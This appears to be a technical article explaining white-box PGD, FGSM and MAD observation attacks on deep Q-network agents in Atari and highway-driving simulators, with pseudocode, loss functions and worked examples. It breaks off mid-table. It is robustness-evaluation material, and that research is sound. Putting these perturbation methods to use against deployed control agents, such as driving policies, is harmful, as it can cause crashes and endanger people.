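# Projected gradient and MAD attacks on deep Q-network agents in Atari games and highway driving simulators

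## What is attacked: Q-network agents and the observations they act on

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2013 to play Atari games from the screen image, is one of the simplest designs. Like other neural networks, a DQN can react strongly to input changes that a person would not notice. An attacker who can slightly alter each observation before it reaches the network can therefore make the agent repeatedly choose bad actions without changing the game or the road.

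Researchers trying to build more robust agents often report scores under two attacks on the agent's observations. Projected gradient descent (PGD) adjusts the observation in many small steps, and maximal action difference (MAD) searches for the observation that shifts the agent's action probabilities the most. Both attack an already trained network, so their success depends on how that network turns an observation into an action.

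### From Q-values to an action

An episode is one game or one drive, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way. During training, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the Q-function of a policy π as the discounted return to expect from taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

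Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

A DQN approximates the Q-function of the best possible policy, Q*, which satisfies the Bellman equation

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state. Training draws past transitions at random from a memory and changes the weights so as to shrink the squared difference between the two sides. The finished network takes in an observation and puts out one number, a Q-value, for each available action.

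At test time the agent takes the greedy action, a*(s) = argmax_a Q(s, a), which depends only on how the Q-values rank. If braking has a Q-value of 6.1 and holding speed has 5.9, the agent brakes, as it would if holding speed had −40. But an attack can change the action far more easily in the first case.

A Q-network agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its policy is a step function of its input. The Q-values change gradually with the observation, but the action stays constant over a region of observations and changes only at the boundary where the two highest Q-values tie. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, express this as a distance between the agent's action distributions at two observations. The distance is 0 if the greedy action is the same and 1 if it differs.

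Gradient-based attacks can't work directly on a step function, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, avoided this problem with DQNs by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. They used the softmax only to compute the attack, and the agent still acted greedily.

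The regions of observations in which an agent chooses the same action can be small and ragged. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) perturbed a single Pong frame along the attack direction and a random perpendicular direction, then coloured each point by the action their agent chose there. The plot was a patchwork, and retraining the agent on noisy or attacked frames seemed to break it up further. Their agent used A3C, which learns action probabilities directly, so the result only suggests that DQNs have similar regions.

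### Game frames and vehicle tables

An Atari agent works from images. In the standard set-up, which Huang and colleagues also used, the program converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 × 84 pixels, rescales the brightness to run from 0 to 1 and stacks the last four frames so that the network can detect motion. The network therefore receives 28,224 numbers per decision. Each frame stays in the stack for four decisions, so an attack that starts afresh at each decision may alter the same frame in four different ways.

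Driving agents usually receive a much smaller input than Atari agents. The common simulator is highway-env, an open-source package. Its default observation is a table with one row per vehicle, starting with the agent's own car, and five columns: a presence flag, position along the road, position across it, and speed in each direction. With five vehicles, that makes 25 numbers. In *RoAd-RL*, a library for testing agents under attack, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) evaluated a DQN on this input in the task highway-v0.

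The simulator rescales positions and speeds before the network receives them. In an example from Farama's *Observations*, the ranges are 100 m for position and 20 m/s for speed, so a neighbouring car 8 m ahead, 4 m to the side and 1.5 m/s slower than the agent is encoded as 0.08, 0.04 and −0.075. If fewer than five vehicles are in view, zeros fill the empty rows, and the presence flag distinguishes an empty row from a real car.

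A pixel change of 0.01 is the same change in brightness anywhere on the screen, but in a vehicle table with the ranges in that example, 0.01 is a metre in one column and 0.2 m/s in another. The scaling also differs between tasks. By default, Farama's code sets the sideways range from the number of lanes, so one lane width is 0.25 on a four-lane road and about 0.33 on a three-lane road. The physical meaning of a limit on the attacker stated in network units therefore depends on the task and its settings.

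Nor does every small change to such a table describe a possible road. An attack that treats all 25 numbers alike can set a presence flag to 0.95, or give an empty row a slight speed. (highway-env can also supply stacked greyscale images, in which case the Atari description applies.)

### The games and the road tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested their DQNs on four Atari games that later robustness papers have largely kept using. In Pong, the agent gains a point when the opponent misses the ball and loses one when it misses the ball itself, and final scores range from −21 to 21. In Freeway, it gains a point each time a chicken crosses a busy road. In BankHeist, a getaway car earns points by robbing banks and blowing up police cars, and in RoadRunner, a bird scores by eating seed and leading a pursuing coyote into trouble. Scoring scales differ widely between the games. Without an attack, the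 agents scored 21 in Pong, about 34 in Freeway, about 1,300 in BankHeist and tens of thousands in RoadRunner.

The driving benchmarks are four highway-env tasks, and *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) reports results on all of them. The first, highway-fast, is a simplified version of highway-v0 that runs about fifteen times faster, with fewer lanes and vehicles and 30 decisions per episode instead of 40. The rewards below come from Farama's *Highway*, *Merge*, *Source code for highway_env.envs.roundabout_env* and *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env*.

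| Task | Earns reward (weight) | Costs reward (weight) | Episode ends at | Default input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highway-fast | Speed between 20 and 30 m/s (0.4); right-hand lane (0.1) | Collision (−1) | Crash or 30 s | 25 numbers |
| merge | Speed between 20 and 30 m/s (0.2); right-hand lane (0.1) | Collision (−1); slowing traffic on the ramp (−0.5); lane change (−0.05) | Crash or end of the merge | 25 numbers |
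| roundabout | Speed (0.2) | Collision (−1); lane change (−0.05) | Crash or 11 s | 25 numbers |
| intersection | Speed between 7 and 9 m/s (1); reaching the exit (1) | Collision (−5) | Crash, arrival or 13 s | 105 numbers |

In the first three tasks the agent chooses among five actions. *SAFE-RL* (2024), a study of how to explain driving agents' decisions, lists them as left, right, idle, faster and slower. The intersection task drops the two lane changes and has a larger default input of 15 vehicles and seven columns, with the two extra columns giving each vehicle's heading. Researchers can change all of these defaults with a line of configuration. Farama now recommends a newer version of merge for new experiments but keeps the old one so that earlier results remain reproducible.

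### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues gave the usual formal description of this kind of attack. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process has the ordinary states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor, plus an adversary ν that replaces the true state s with a perturbed one, ν(s). The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the reward and the next state still depend on s. In one of their examples, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

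An adversary free to show the agent anything at all would make the problem trivial, so ν(s) must lie in a set B(s) of allowed observations. For images and vehicle tables alike, the usual choice is a ball in the ℓ∞ norm, the norm that measures a change by its largest single entry:

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

An attack may change every pixel or table entry at once, each by at most ε, the perturbation budget, in either direction. This "ball" of allowed changes is a square in two dimensions and, for an Atari agent, a box in 28,224 dimensions, one for each input number. The large number of inputs helps explain how changes of a fraction of a grey level can add up to a different action.

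For a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues proved that a strongest adversary exists and that its effect satisfies a Bellman equation of its own. With a greedy Q-network the equation takes a simple form. Let A(s) be the set of actions that are greedy for at least one observation in B(s). The value of state s under the strongest attack is then

Ṽ(s) = min over a in A(s) of E[ r + γṼ(s′) ]

B(s) matters only because it determines which actions the attacker can force. If there is only one, the attacker can't change what the agent does in that state. If there are more, the strongest attacker forces the one that leads to the lowest future return, which may not be the action that looks worst at the moment. PGD and MAD search B(s) at each step for an observation that scores well on some immediate measure. They don't plan over later steps, so they don't solve this equation. The agent's return under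 either attack is equal to or higher than the true worst case.

Theory is little help in estimating how much higher. Zhang and colleagues bounded the loss from the strongest attack by a constant α times the largest distance between the agent's action distributions at a state and at any allowed perturbation of it. For a DQN, that distance is 0 or 1. If no allowed change can flip the greedy action in any state, the bound is zero and the agent is safe. A single vulnerable state raises the bound to α, which at a discount factor of 0.99 is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward. This is too loose to be useful, because two discounted returns can never differ by more than 200 times that reward. Without a proof that no action can flip, researchers have to run the attacks and measure the scores.

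### What one changed action costs

In this example, which uses invented Q-values, a car in the roundabout task is making its third decision as another vehicle crosses in front. On the true observation, the network gives 6.1 for slower, 5.9 for idle and less for the other actions, so the car brakes. One perturbation lowers the first two values to 5.2 and 5.1. Both estimates are now badly off, but the car still brakes, so the next state is unchanged and the agent loses no reward. A different perturbation puts slower at 6.0 and idle at 6.05. The estimates barely change, but idle now has the highest value, so the car holds its speed and hits the other vehicle.

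The simulator rescales rewards in this task so that the reward for each step is at most 1, and at least 0.83 if the car stays on the road and doesn't crash or change lanes. Eleven such steps give a total between 9.2 and 11. If the car crashes on the third step, the total is at most about 2.2. Most of the gap comes from losing the rewards for the remaining eight steps, and only a small part comes from the collision penalty.

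A single wrong action does less damage in Pong. Huang and colleagues show a DQN that would have hit the ball given the true frame but misses it given the perturbed one. The miss loses the agent one point, so the attacker has to cause more misses to make it lose the game. Some changed actions have no effect. Kos and Song checked Pong's six actions by hand and found that they have only three distinct effects, so the agent may switch actions while its paddle does the same thing. More generally, Korkmaz (2022) argues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* that the action an agent switches to is not guaranteed to be worse than the original, since no label marks the correct action. The proportion of decisions an attack changes is therefore a poor substitute for the agent's return under attack.

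### White-box access and the first attacks

The PGD and MAD attacks reported in robustness tables normally assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute how any output responds to any input. The attacker also reads the true observation at each step and writes the altered one directly into the network's input. Huang and colleagues found that changes of at most 0.001 per pixel often cut an agent's score by half or more. Neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so changes this small disappear when the picture is converted back to 8-bit form, and an attacker who could only alter the image on the screen could not make them.

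Few real attackers would have white-box access. Huang and colleagues also tried black-box attacks, in which they computed the perturbation on a different network trained for the same game. These attacks lowered scores less, but still significantly in most games. White-box access is the sensible assumption for a test of robustness, because an agent that withstands attacks only while its weights are secret has shown little robustness.

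The paper by Huang and colleagues is one of two from early 2017 usually treated as the start of this line of research. They attacked agents trained with DQN and two other methods on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Their attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step where PGD takes many. All three types of agent were vulnerable, and performance tended to fall most for the DQNs. In an independent submission to the same workshop, Kos and Song used FGSM against their A3C agent on Pong and found it far more damaging than random noise. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) recounts that Behzadan and Munir argued the same year that Q-networks in particular are vulnerable, including to attacks during training.

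## Building a projected gradient attack on a Q-network

FGSM and PGD both start from a loss, a number that rises as the agent gets closer to choosing a different action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, calls computing the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's input the most fundamental operation in white-box attacks. An attack holds the weights fixed and uses the same backpropagation code as training to compute how the loss changes with each pixel or table entry, rather than with each weight.

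### The algorithm line by line

Let s be the clean observation, L the loss, ε the perturbation budget, α the step size and K the number of steps. The limits lo and hi bound the values an input can take, which are 0 and 1 for rescaled pixels. The attacker runs these lines at every decision:

```
1  a* ← argmax_a Q(s, a)
2  x ← s            (or s + u, each entry of u random in [−ε, ε])
3  repeat K times:
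4      g ← gradient of L(x, a*) with respect to x
5      x ← x + α · sign(g)
6      x ← min(max(x, s − ε), s + ε)
7      x ← min(max(x, lo), hi)
8  give x to the agent, which takes argmax_a Q(x, a)
```

Line 1 records a*, the greedy action at the clean observation, and has to stay outside the loop. If the attacker recomputed a* at every step, the new action would replace the original one in the loss as soon as the attack succeeded, and the next step could push the agent back to its original choice.

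Line 5 uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an input with a slope of 0.001 moves as far as one with a slope of 5. This suits the ℓ∞ ball, which limits each input separately, so changing one input less doesn't allow a larger change to another. Other norms need different steps. Huang and colleagues also tried an ℓ1 constraint, which limits the total change across all pixels, and their attack concentrated the change on a few influential pixels. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one.

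Line 6 is PGD's projection step. It clips each entry separately, which gives the nearest allowed point because the allowed set is a box. Line 7 then clips again to remove impossible values, such as a pixel brighter than white. Because the clean observation s is valid, this second clipping can only move an entry closer to s, so the perturbation stays within the budget. For a vehicle table, the attacker can also set the presence column of g to zero, which leaves those flags unchanged.

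FGSM is PGD with K = 1, α = ε and a clean start. For a linear function w·x, its change ε·sign(w) raises the output as much as any allowed change can, by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 28,224 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the output rises by about 1.1, even though no pixel changes by more than one grey level. Deep networks aren't linear, but Huang and colleagues note that they often learn functions made of surprisingly large linear pieces. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can change direction when it crosses into another piece.

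PGD's extra steps matter most against agents trained to resist attack. *ACADIA* (Ali, Al Ameedi et al., 2022) compared FGSM and PGD at a budget of 8/255. In Pong, both reduced an ordinary DQN's score to the minimum of −21. Against a DQN trained with the robustness method RADIAL, FGSM changed 28% of the actions and the agent still scored 20.7, while 20-step PGD changed 99% and reduced the score to −20.9. Testing with FGSM alone would have made that agent look almost perfectly robust. In BankHeist, FGSM changed 47% of the RADIAL agent's actions and PGD changed 99%, but the agent scored almost nothing under either attack.

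### What each loss aims at

PGD specifies the optimiser but not the loss, so two attacks with the same budget and number of steps can optimise different losses. Attacks on Q-networks use one of three losses. Two of these need the softmax of the Q-values at the perturbed observation, written here as p(a | x).

Cross-entropy against the clean greedy action is

L = −log p(a* | x)

Raising it makes the greedy action less probable, whichever action gains. This is an untargeted attack. Its gradient is a weighted sum over the other actions, in which each action's weight is its current probability:

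∇L = Σ_{a ≠ a*} p(a | x) · ∇[ Q(x, a) − Q(x, a*) ]

Cross-entropy doesn't directly show whether the agent's action has changed. If the original greedy action has a probability of 0.4, the agent still takes it when the other two actions have 0.3 each, but switches when they have 0.45 and 0.15. The loss is the same in both cases.

The margin loss is the lead of the best other action over the greedy one:

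L = max_{a ≠ a*} Q(x, a) − Q(x, a*)

This objective is also untargeted, and it is positive exactly when the action has changed. Its gradient involves only two actions at a time, the greedy action and the current runner-up.

A targeted attack pushes the agent towards one particular action. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, chose the action a_w with the lowest Q-value at the clean observation and maximised

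L = log p(a_w | x)

They objected to the loss used by Huang and colleagues because lowering the probability of the best action need not raise that of the worst. They pointed out that an agent has a worst action, whereas an image classifier has no worst wrong label. The argument assumes that the Q-values are close to correct, including for bad actions that a trained agent seldom takes.

Pattanaik and colleagues tested their attack on agents trained with double DQN (a DQN variant that reduces overestimated Q-values) in two small control tasks, cart-pole and mountain car. The attack computes one gradient, tries several random step lengths along it and keeps the candidate that triggers the action with the lowest value in the true state. It lowered returns more than the attack of Huang and colleagues. A version that applied the same check to random noise also beat that attack. Another version,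 which followed the gradient for many steps and kept the final point without checking it, did worse than the random-noise version. The check may explain much of the advantage, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the loss. Random trials also cover the allowed set far better in these tasks, which have only a few input numbers, than they could with an Atari screen.

### Which loss published attacks use

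Zhang and colleagues use the margin loss in SA-DQN, their robust training method, where PGD is one of two ways to find the worst perturbation of each training observation. They and *SA DQN*, the page for their code, describe the test attack as untargeted PGD, a description that fits cross-entropy and the margin loss equally well.

| Source | Attack | Loss | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | FGSM | Cross-entropy against the greedy action, softmax temperature 1 | 1 |
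| Pattanaik and colleagues | Gradient attack | Cross-entropy towards the lowest-Q action | 1 gradient, several step lengths |
| Zhang and colleagues, training | PGD | Margin | Not specified |
| Zhang and colleagues, tests | PGD | Described as untargeted | 10, and 50 for the most robust agents |
| Ali and colleagues | PGD and variants | Cross-entropy | 20 steps of 2/255 |
| Mohan and colleagues | PGD in the RoAd-RL library | Described as policy loss | 10 steps of ε/10 by default |

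Later papers sometimes describe this history loosely. For example, Mohan and colleagues credit Pattanaik and colleagues with bringing PGD to reinforcement learning, but the main attack in Pattanaik and colleagues' paper computes a single gradient and bounds the ℓ2 norm (straight-line distance) of the change. To reproduce a PGD score, a reader needs the attack's loss and step size as well as its name.

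### Valuing the action in the true state

A Q-value depends on both an observation and an action, and a perturbation can change both. Zhang and colleagues found a related error in the attack that Pattanaik and colleagues built for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force on a robot's joint. The agents there use DDPG, a method with an actor network π that outputs the action and a critic network that estimates Q(s, a).

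The attacker shows the actor a false observation ŝ, but the resulting action π(ŝ) takes effect in the true state s. The quantity to minimise is therefore Q(s, π(ŝ)). Pattanaik and colleagues followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) instead, which has two parts:

∇Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) = ∂Q/∂ŝ + (∂Q/∂π)(∂π/∂ŝ)

The first part measures how much worse the situation looks when the action stays the same. A false observation doesn't make the real situation any worse, so this part pulls the search in an irrelevant direction. Zhang and colleagues dropped it, evaluated the second part with the critic at the true state, and reported that the corrected attack was more successful. Pattanaik and colleagues did use the true state to compare candidates along the line, so the error affected only the search direction.

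A DQN has no separate actor, but an attacker can make the corresponding mistake by minimising max_a Q(x, a). This finds an observation at which every action has a low Q-value, but the agent may still choose the same action, as the braking car did in the roundabout example. All three losses above avoid this because they depend only on differences between Q-values at x. Pattanaik and colleagues' version of the attack for double DQN also scores each candidate's action in the true state, so it doesn't need the correction.

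For a DQN, the corrected objective is to minimise Q(s, argmax_a Q(x, a)), the clean value of the action the agent takes when it observes x. This value changes only when the chosen action changes, so it has no useful gradient. One workaround is to target each action in turn, starting with the lowest clean Q-value, and stop at the first success. Another is to minimise the smooth average Σ_a p(a | x) Q(s, a) while holding the clean values Q(s, a) constant. Cross-entropy and the margin loss do neither, so a switch to an action of nearly equal value counts as a full success. Even the action with the lowest clean Q-value may not be the most harmful, because Q-values assume that the agent will act well afterwards, which is not the case when it is attacked at every step.

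### A worked example

Take an agent with two inputs between 0 and 1, three actions and linear Q-functions:

Q_A = 3.5 − 2x₁ + x₂
Q_B = 0.75 − x₁ + 2x₂
Q_C = 0.2 + 3x₁ − x₂

The clean observation is (0.5, 0.5), where A is the greedy action. The budget ε is 0.3, far larger than a realistic one, to keep the arithmetic simple. The attack uses the margin loss, starts from this observation, and takes K = 3 steps of size α = ε/K = 0.1. The gradient of Q_B − Q_A is (1, 1), and the gradient of Q_C − Q_A is (5, −2).

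| After step | x | Q_A | Q_B | Q_C | Margin | Signs for next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.20 | −1.75 | +, + |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | 2.90 | 1.35 | 1.40 | −1.50 | +, − |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.5) | 2.60 | 1.05 | 1.80 | −0.80 | +, − |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.30 | 0.75 | 2.20 | −0.10 | |

At the start B is the runner-up, so the attack raises both inputs. After one step C has overtaken B, and the attack has to lower the second input instead. The second step only returns that input to 0.5, and it ends at 0.4, although the budget allowed 0.2. The agent still takes A, so the attack has failed. At the allowed observation (0.8, 0.2), C would beat A by 2.4 to 2.1.

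The same attack succeeds with steps of 0.2. It moves to (0.7, 0.7), then to (0.8, 0.5) after the projection reduces the first input from 0.9 to 0.8, and then to (0.8, 0.3), where C leads by 2.3 to 2.2.

With the cross-entropy loss, the attack succeeds even with steps of 0.1. B and C have nearly equal probabilities at the start, so C's −2 outweighs B's +1 and the second input decreases from the first step. FGSM reaches (0.8, 0.2) in its single step with this loss, but with the margin loss it reaches (0.8, 0.8) and fails.

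This advantage depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every Q-value by 20, as if the game counted points in smaller units, leaves the agent's action unchanged at every observation. But the softmax now gives B about 2.7 times the probability of C at the start, so B's +1 outweighs C's contribution. Cross-entropy follows the same path as the margin loss and fails in three steps of 0.1.

The push towards the lowest-Q action also works here, because C has the lowest Q-value and an allowed observation can make it greedy. If the constant for B is changed to 1.95 and the constant for C to −0.2, no allowed observation makes C greedy. The targeted attack still moves the observation to (0.8, 0.2), where the agent takes A. Both untargeted losses move it to (0.8, 0.8), where the agent switches to B because its Q-value is highest, by 2.75 to 2.70. None of the three losses is always best, so running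 more than one and keeping the most damaging result covers more cases.

### Step size and random starts

With a clean start and α = ε/K, the K steps add up to exactly ε, so an input reaches the edge of its allowed range only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If r of the K signs are reversed, the input ends at (1 − 2r/K)ε from its clean value, which is a third of the budget in the example and 80% of it for one reversal in ten steps. Increasing K under this rule makes each step smaller without increasing the total path length. The rule is common in ready-made code. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch attack library, uses five steps of 0.02 with a budget of 0.1 and no random start, and RoAd-RL defaults to ten steps of ε/10.

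FGSM moves every input with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its range in one step, so a PGD attack with such small steps can be weaker. Mohan and colleagues found this for their DQNs. They measured the area under the curve of return against budget, as a fraction of the area without an attack. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task with eight inputs, FGSM reduced this fraction to 0.793 and PGD only to 0.848. In highway-v0, the figures were 0.969 and 0.989. They suggest that one gradient step is enough to cross the boundary between actions, which would explain why FGSM works but not why PGD's ten steps do less damage.

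The step size is one possible cause, and the reference action is another. The loss function in their library takes only an observation as input, so it may recompute the greedy action from the perturbed observation at each step. If so, the attack makes the mistake that line 1 of the algorithm avoids. This would not affect FGSM, which takes only one step. A third possibility is that PGD changed more actions but the changes did less harm.

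Larger steps remove the shortfall. Ali and colleagues used 20 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, enough to cross an input's whole allowed range more than twice. However, larger steps can make inputs bounce back and forth near the end of the attack, so the last observation may not be the best one found. Keeping the observation with the highest loss from any step solves this and needs only one more evaluation of the network, at the final point.

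A random start places the first x somewhere inside the ball. This helps when the gradient at the clean observation is misleading. Some objectives need either a random start or added noise, such as the KL divergence used by MAD, whose gradient is zero at the clean observation. But with a step size of α = ε/K, a random start can keep inputs from reaching the edge of the ball. Suppose an input's gradient always points up. The input reaches the upper edge if it starts above its clean value, but if it starts below, it stops short of the edge by the same distance. On average an input ends at 75% of the budget, so this attack changes a linear function only three quarters as much as FGSM does. A step size of at least 2ε/K lets every input reach either edge from any starting point.

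Restarting from several random points and keeping the best result makes the search wider. The cost grows in proportion to the number of restarts.

### Momentum and cost

Momentum carries part of each earlier gradient into the next step, so that a single odd gradient has less influence. In the version that Ali and colleagues adapted from image classification, the attack keeps a running total

g_k = μ · g_{k−1} + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

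and steps along sign(g_k). The decay factor μ sets how long old gradients count, and dividing by the sum of absolute entries gives every gradient equal weight. One of their own variants adds a random first step of size α to this. Another uses the Adam optimiser, which also rescales each input's step by the recent size of its gradient, and drops the sign.

Momentum can also delay a necessary change of direction. In the worked example with the margin loss, a step size of 0.1, and μ = 1, the first gradient keeps the second input rising for an extra step. The attack ends at (0.8, 0.6), where A leads C by 0.5, compared with 0.1 without momentum.

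In the tests by Ali and colleagues, momentum made little difference to untargeted attacks. The RADIAL agent scored −20.5 in Pong under the momentum attack and −20.9 under PGD. In RoadRunner it scored 3 under momentum and 17 under PGD, both negligible for that game. Without a random start, the momentum attack changed only 75% of the actions in Pong, compared with 99% for PGD, but adding a random first step raised this to 99%. Momentum helped more clearly when the attacker tried to force a randomly chosen action at every step. Against an ordinary DQN in RoadRunner, PGD succeeded 76% of the time and momentum 96%. Momentum may therefore be more useful for pushing the agent towards the lowest-Q action than for attacks that use cross-entropy against the greedy action.

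Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so running time grows in proportion to K. On a two-processor cloud machine without a graphics card, Ali and colleagues measured 6 milliseconds per decision in Pong for FGSM, 94 for 20-step PGD and 128 for 20 steps with momentum. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the action, took 716 milliseconds with 1,000 steps. An evaluator can pause the simulator while the attack runs, so these times limit only how many episodes can be tested. At 94 milliseconds per decision, the attack adds about a minute and a half to an episode of 1,000 decisions. In a game with 18 actions, trying each of the 17 alternatives as a target could raise that to almost half an hour.

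## Building a MAD attack and adapting it to a Q-network

The PGD losses for a Q-network use particular actions, usually the greedy action and those competing with it. MAD instead looks for the allowed observation at which the agent's whole action distribution differs most from its distribution at the clean observation. Zhang and colleagues proposed it for agents with continuous actions. A greedy DQN has no useful distribution to compare, so anyone running MAD on one must first construct a distribution, and how they construct it affects which observations the attack finds.

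### An attack that needs no critic

Zhang and colleagues ran MAD on agents trained with DDPG and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a method that learns action probabilities directly. The earlier attack by Pattanaik and colleagues needs a critic that estimates Q(s, a). PPO's critic estimates only the value of a state, and DDPG's critic can be inaccurate for actions the agent rarely takes. MAD uses the policy network alone. At each step it looks for

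ŝ = argmax over x in B(s) of KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|x) )

For a finite set of actions, the divergence is

KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|x) ) = Σ_a π(a|s) · log[ π(a|s) / π(a|x) ]

A PPO agent with continuous actions usually draws each action from a normal distribution. The mean μ(s) depends on the observation and the covariance Σ usually doesn't, in which case the divergence reduces to

KL = ½ (μ(s) − μ(x))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(x))

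Suppose such an agent steers a car with a mean steering value of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. An observation that moves the mean to 0.35 gives a divergence of 0.15² / (2 × 0.10²) = 1.125. An observation that moves it to 0.05 gives the same divergence, even if only one of these changes takes the car off the road.

DDPG outputs a single action with no spread, so Zhang and colleagues set Σ to the identity matrix. MAD then maximises the squared distance between the actions chosen at the original and perturbed observations. Multiplying Σ by a positive constant would only rescale this objective, so the same perturbed observation would still maximise it. The corresponding setting for a DQN does change the result.

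### What the value bound supports

The motivation for MAD comes from the bound on lost value in the state-adversarial framework. It uses the total variation distance,

D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common. If V(s) is the agent's value without an attack and Ṽ(s) is again its value under the strongest one, the bound is

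max_s [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max_s max_{x in B(s)} D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|x) )

α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] · max |r|

Pinsker's inequality, D_TV ≤ √(KL/2), uses the KL divergence to set an upper limit on this distance. In the steering example, the limit is 0.75 and the true distance is about 0.55. The KL divergence is easier to work with because it has a simple formula for normal distributions.

Both inequalities are upper bounds. If the KL divergence is small at every allowed observation, the total variation distance and the loss of value must also be small, but a large divergence doesn't guarantee that either is large. The theorem is therefore a good reason to penalise divergence during training, as Zhang and colleagues did for PPO and DDPG, but a weaker reason to expect the observation with the largest divergence to do the most harm.

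Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a grid world where pushing the agent away from its preferred action at every step doesn't lead to the worst outcome. The best and worst routes pass through the same square, and both go right from there. The attack stops the agent from moving right, which keeps it away from the penalty. The argument covers both MAD and untargeted PGD.

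### Leaving the clean observation

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero at the clean observation, so that point is a minimum. The gradient there is zero, and a PGD attack that starts there never moves. The agent would then earn the same return as without an attack and look perfectly robust. In practice, rounding errors can leave tiny nonzero gradient entries, which the sign function turns into full-sized steps. Faulty code may therefore still produce some kind of attack, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

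Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step. With step size η and a setting β that reduces the noise as it grows, the attack runs as follows:

```
1  p ← π(·|s), held constant
2  x ← s
3  repeat K times:
4      g ← gradient of KL(p ‖ π(·|x)) with respect to x
5      ξ ← fresh noise, each entry drawn from N(0, 1)
6      x ← x + η · g + √(2η/β) · ξ
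7      clip x to the budget and to the valid input range
8  give x to the agent
```

On the first pass, g is zero and only the noise moves x. From the second pass on, the gradient points away from the clean distribution. A random start followed by ordinary PGD steps has the same effect. An attacker can also take the sign of the noisy gradient in line 6.

The noise needs scaling to the budget. With ε = 1/255 (about 0.004), η = ε/10 and β = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.028, seven times the budget. On its own it would push about 89% of pixels past the limit at every step, and clipping would leave each of them at a randomly chosen edge of the allowed range. Unless the gradients are very large, the result is close to random noise. Using a larger β or shrinking the noise as the attack proceeds prevents this.

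Noise also determines the direction in which the search starts. Close to the clean observation, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so a small step and its opposite produce almost the same divergence. For an agent with two actions, one of those steps narrows the greedy action's lead and the other widens it. Some starts therefore lead to observations at which the agent favours its original action more strongly. Restarts help if the attacker chooses a result that changes the action over one that only has a higher divergence.

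### Turning Q-values into a distribution

For a greedy DQN, the total variation distance is always 0 or 1 and the KL divergence is 0 or infinite, so neither provides a useful gradient for the attack.

The usual repair is the softmax that Huang and colleagues used for FGSM, here with a temperature T:

p(a | x) = exp(Q(x, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(x, b)/T)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the greedy action, and a high one spreads it evenly. Substituting these probabilities for π gives an objective with the gradient

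∇KL = (1/T) Σ_a [ p(a|x) − p(a|s) ] · ∇Q(x, a)

The bracket is zero for every action at x = s, so a DQN version also needs noise or a random start. Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the softmax unchanged, so MAD avoids perturbations that merely lower all the Q-values equally.

Two features of the original attack don't carry over to a Q-network. Avoiding a critic has no benefit, because a Q-network already supplies a value for every action. The softmax probabilities also don't enter the bound on the agent's lost value, because the agent still acts greedily. An attack on the softmax measures how much the behaviour of a hypothetical agent that samples its actions from those probabilities would change.

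Cross-entropy PGD fits the same formula if p(·|s) is replaced by a distribution with probability 1 on the greedy action a*. The KL divergence then becomes −log p(a*|x), which is the cross-entropy loss. Raising this loss always makes a* less probable, but MAD's objective is lowest at the agent's clean probabilities, so raising it can make a* either more or less probable.

### A case where MAD and PGD disagree

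Suppose a DQN with three actions has clean Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5. At T = 1, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. The attacker compares two observations that the budget allows, A and B. Row C shows a third observation, which a larger budget might allow.

| Observation | Q-values | Greedy action | KL from clean | Cross-entropy on action 1 | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
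| Clean | 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | −0.1 |
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.86 | 0.1 |
| B | 4.0, 1.9, 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.14 | −2.1 |
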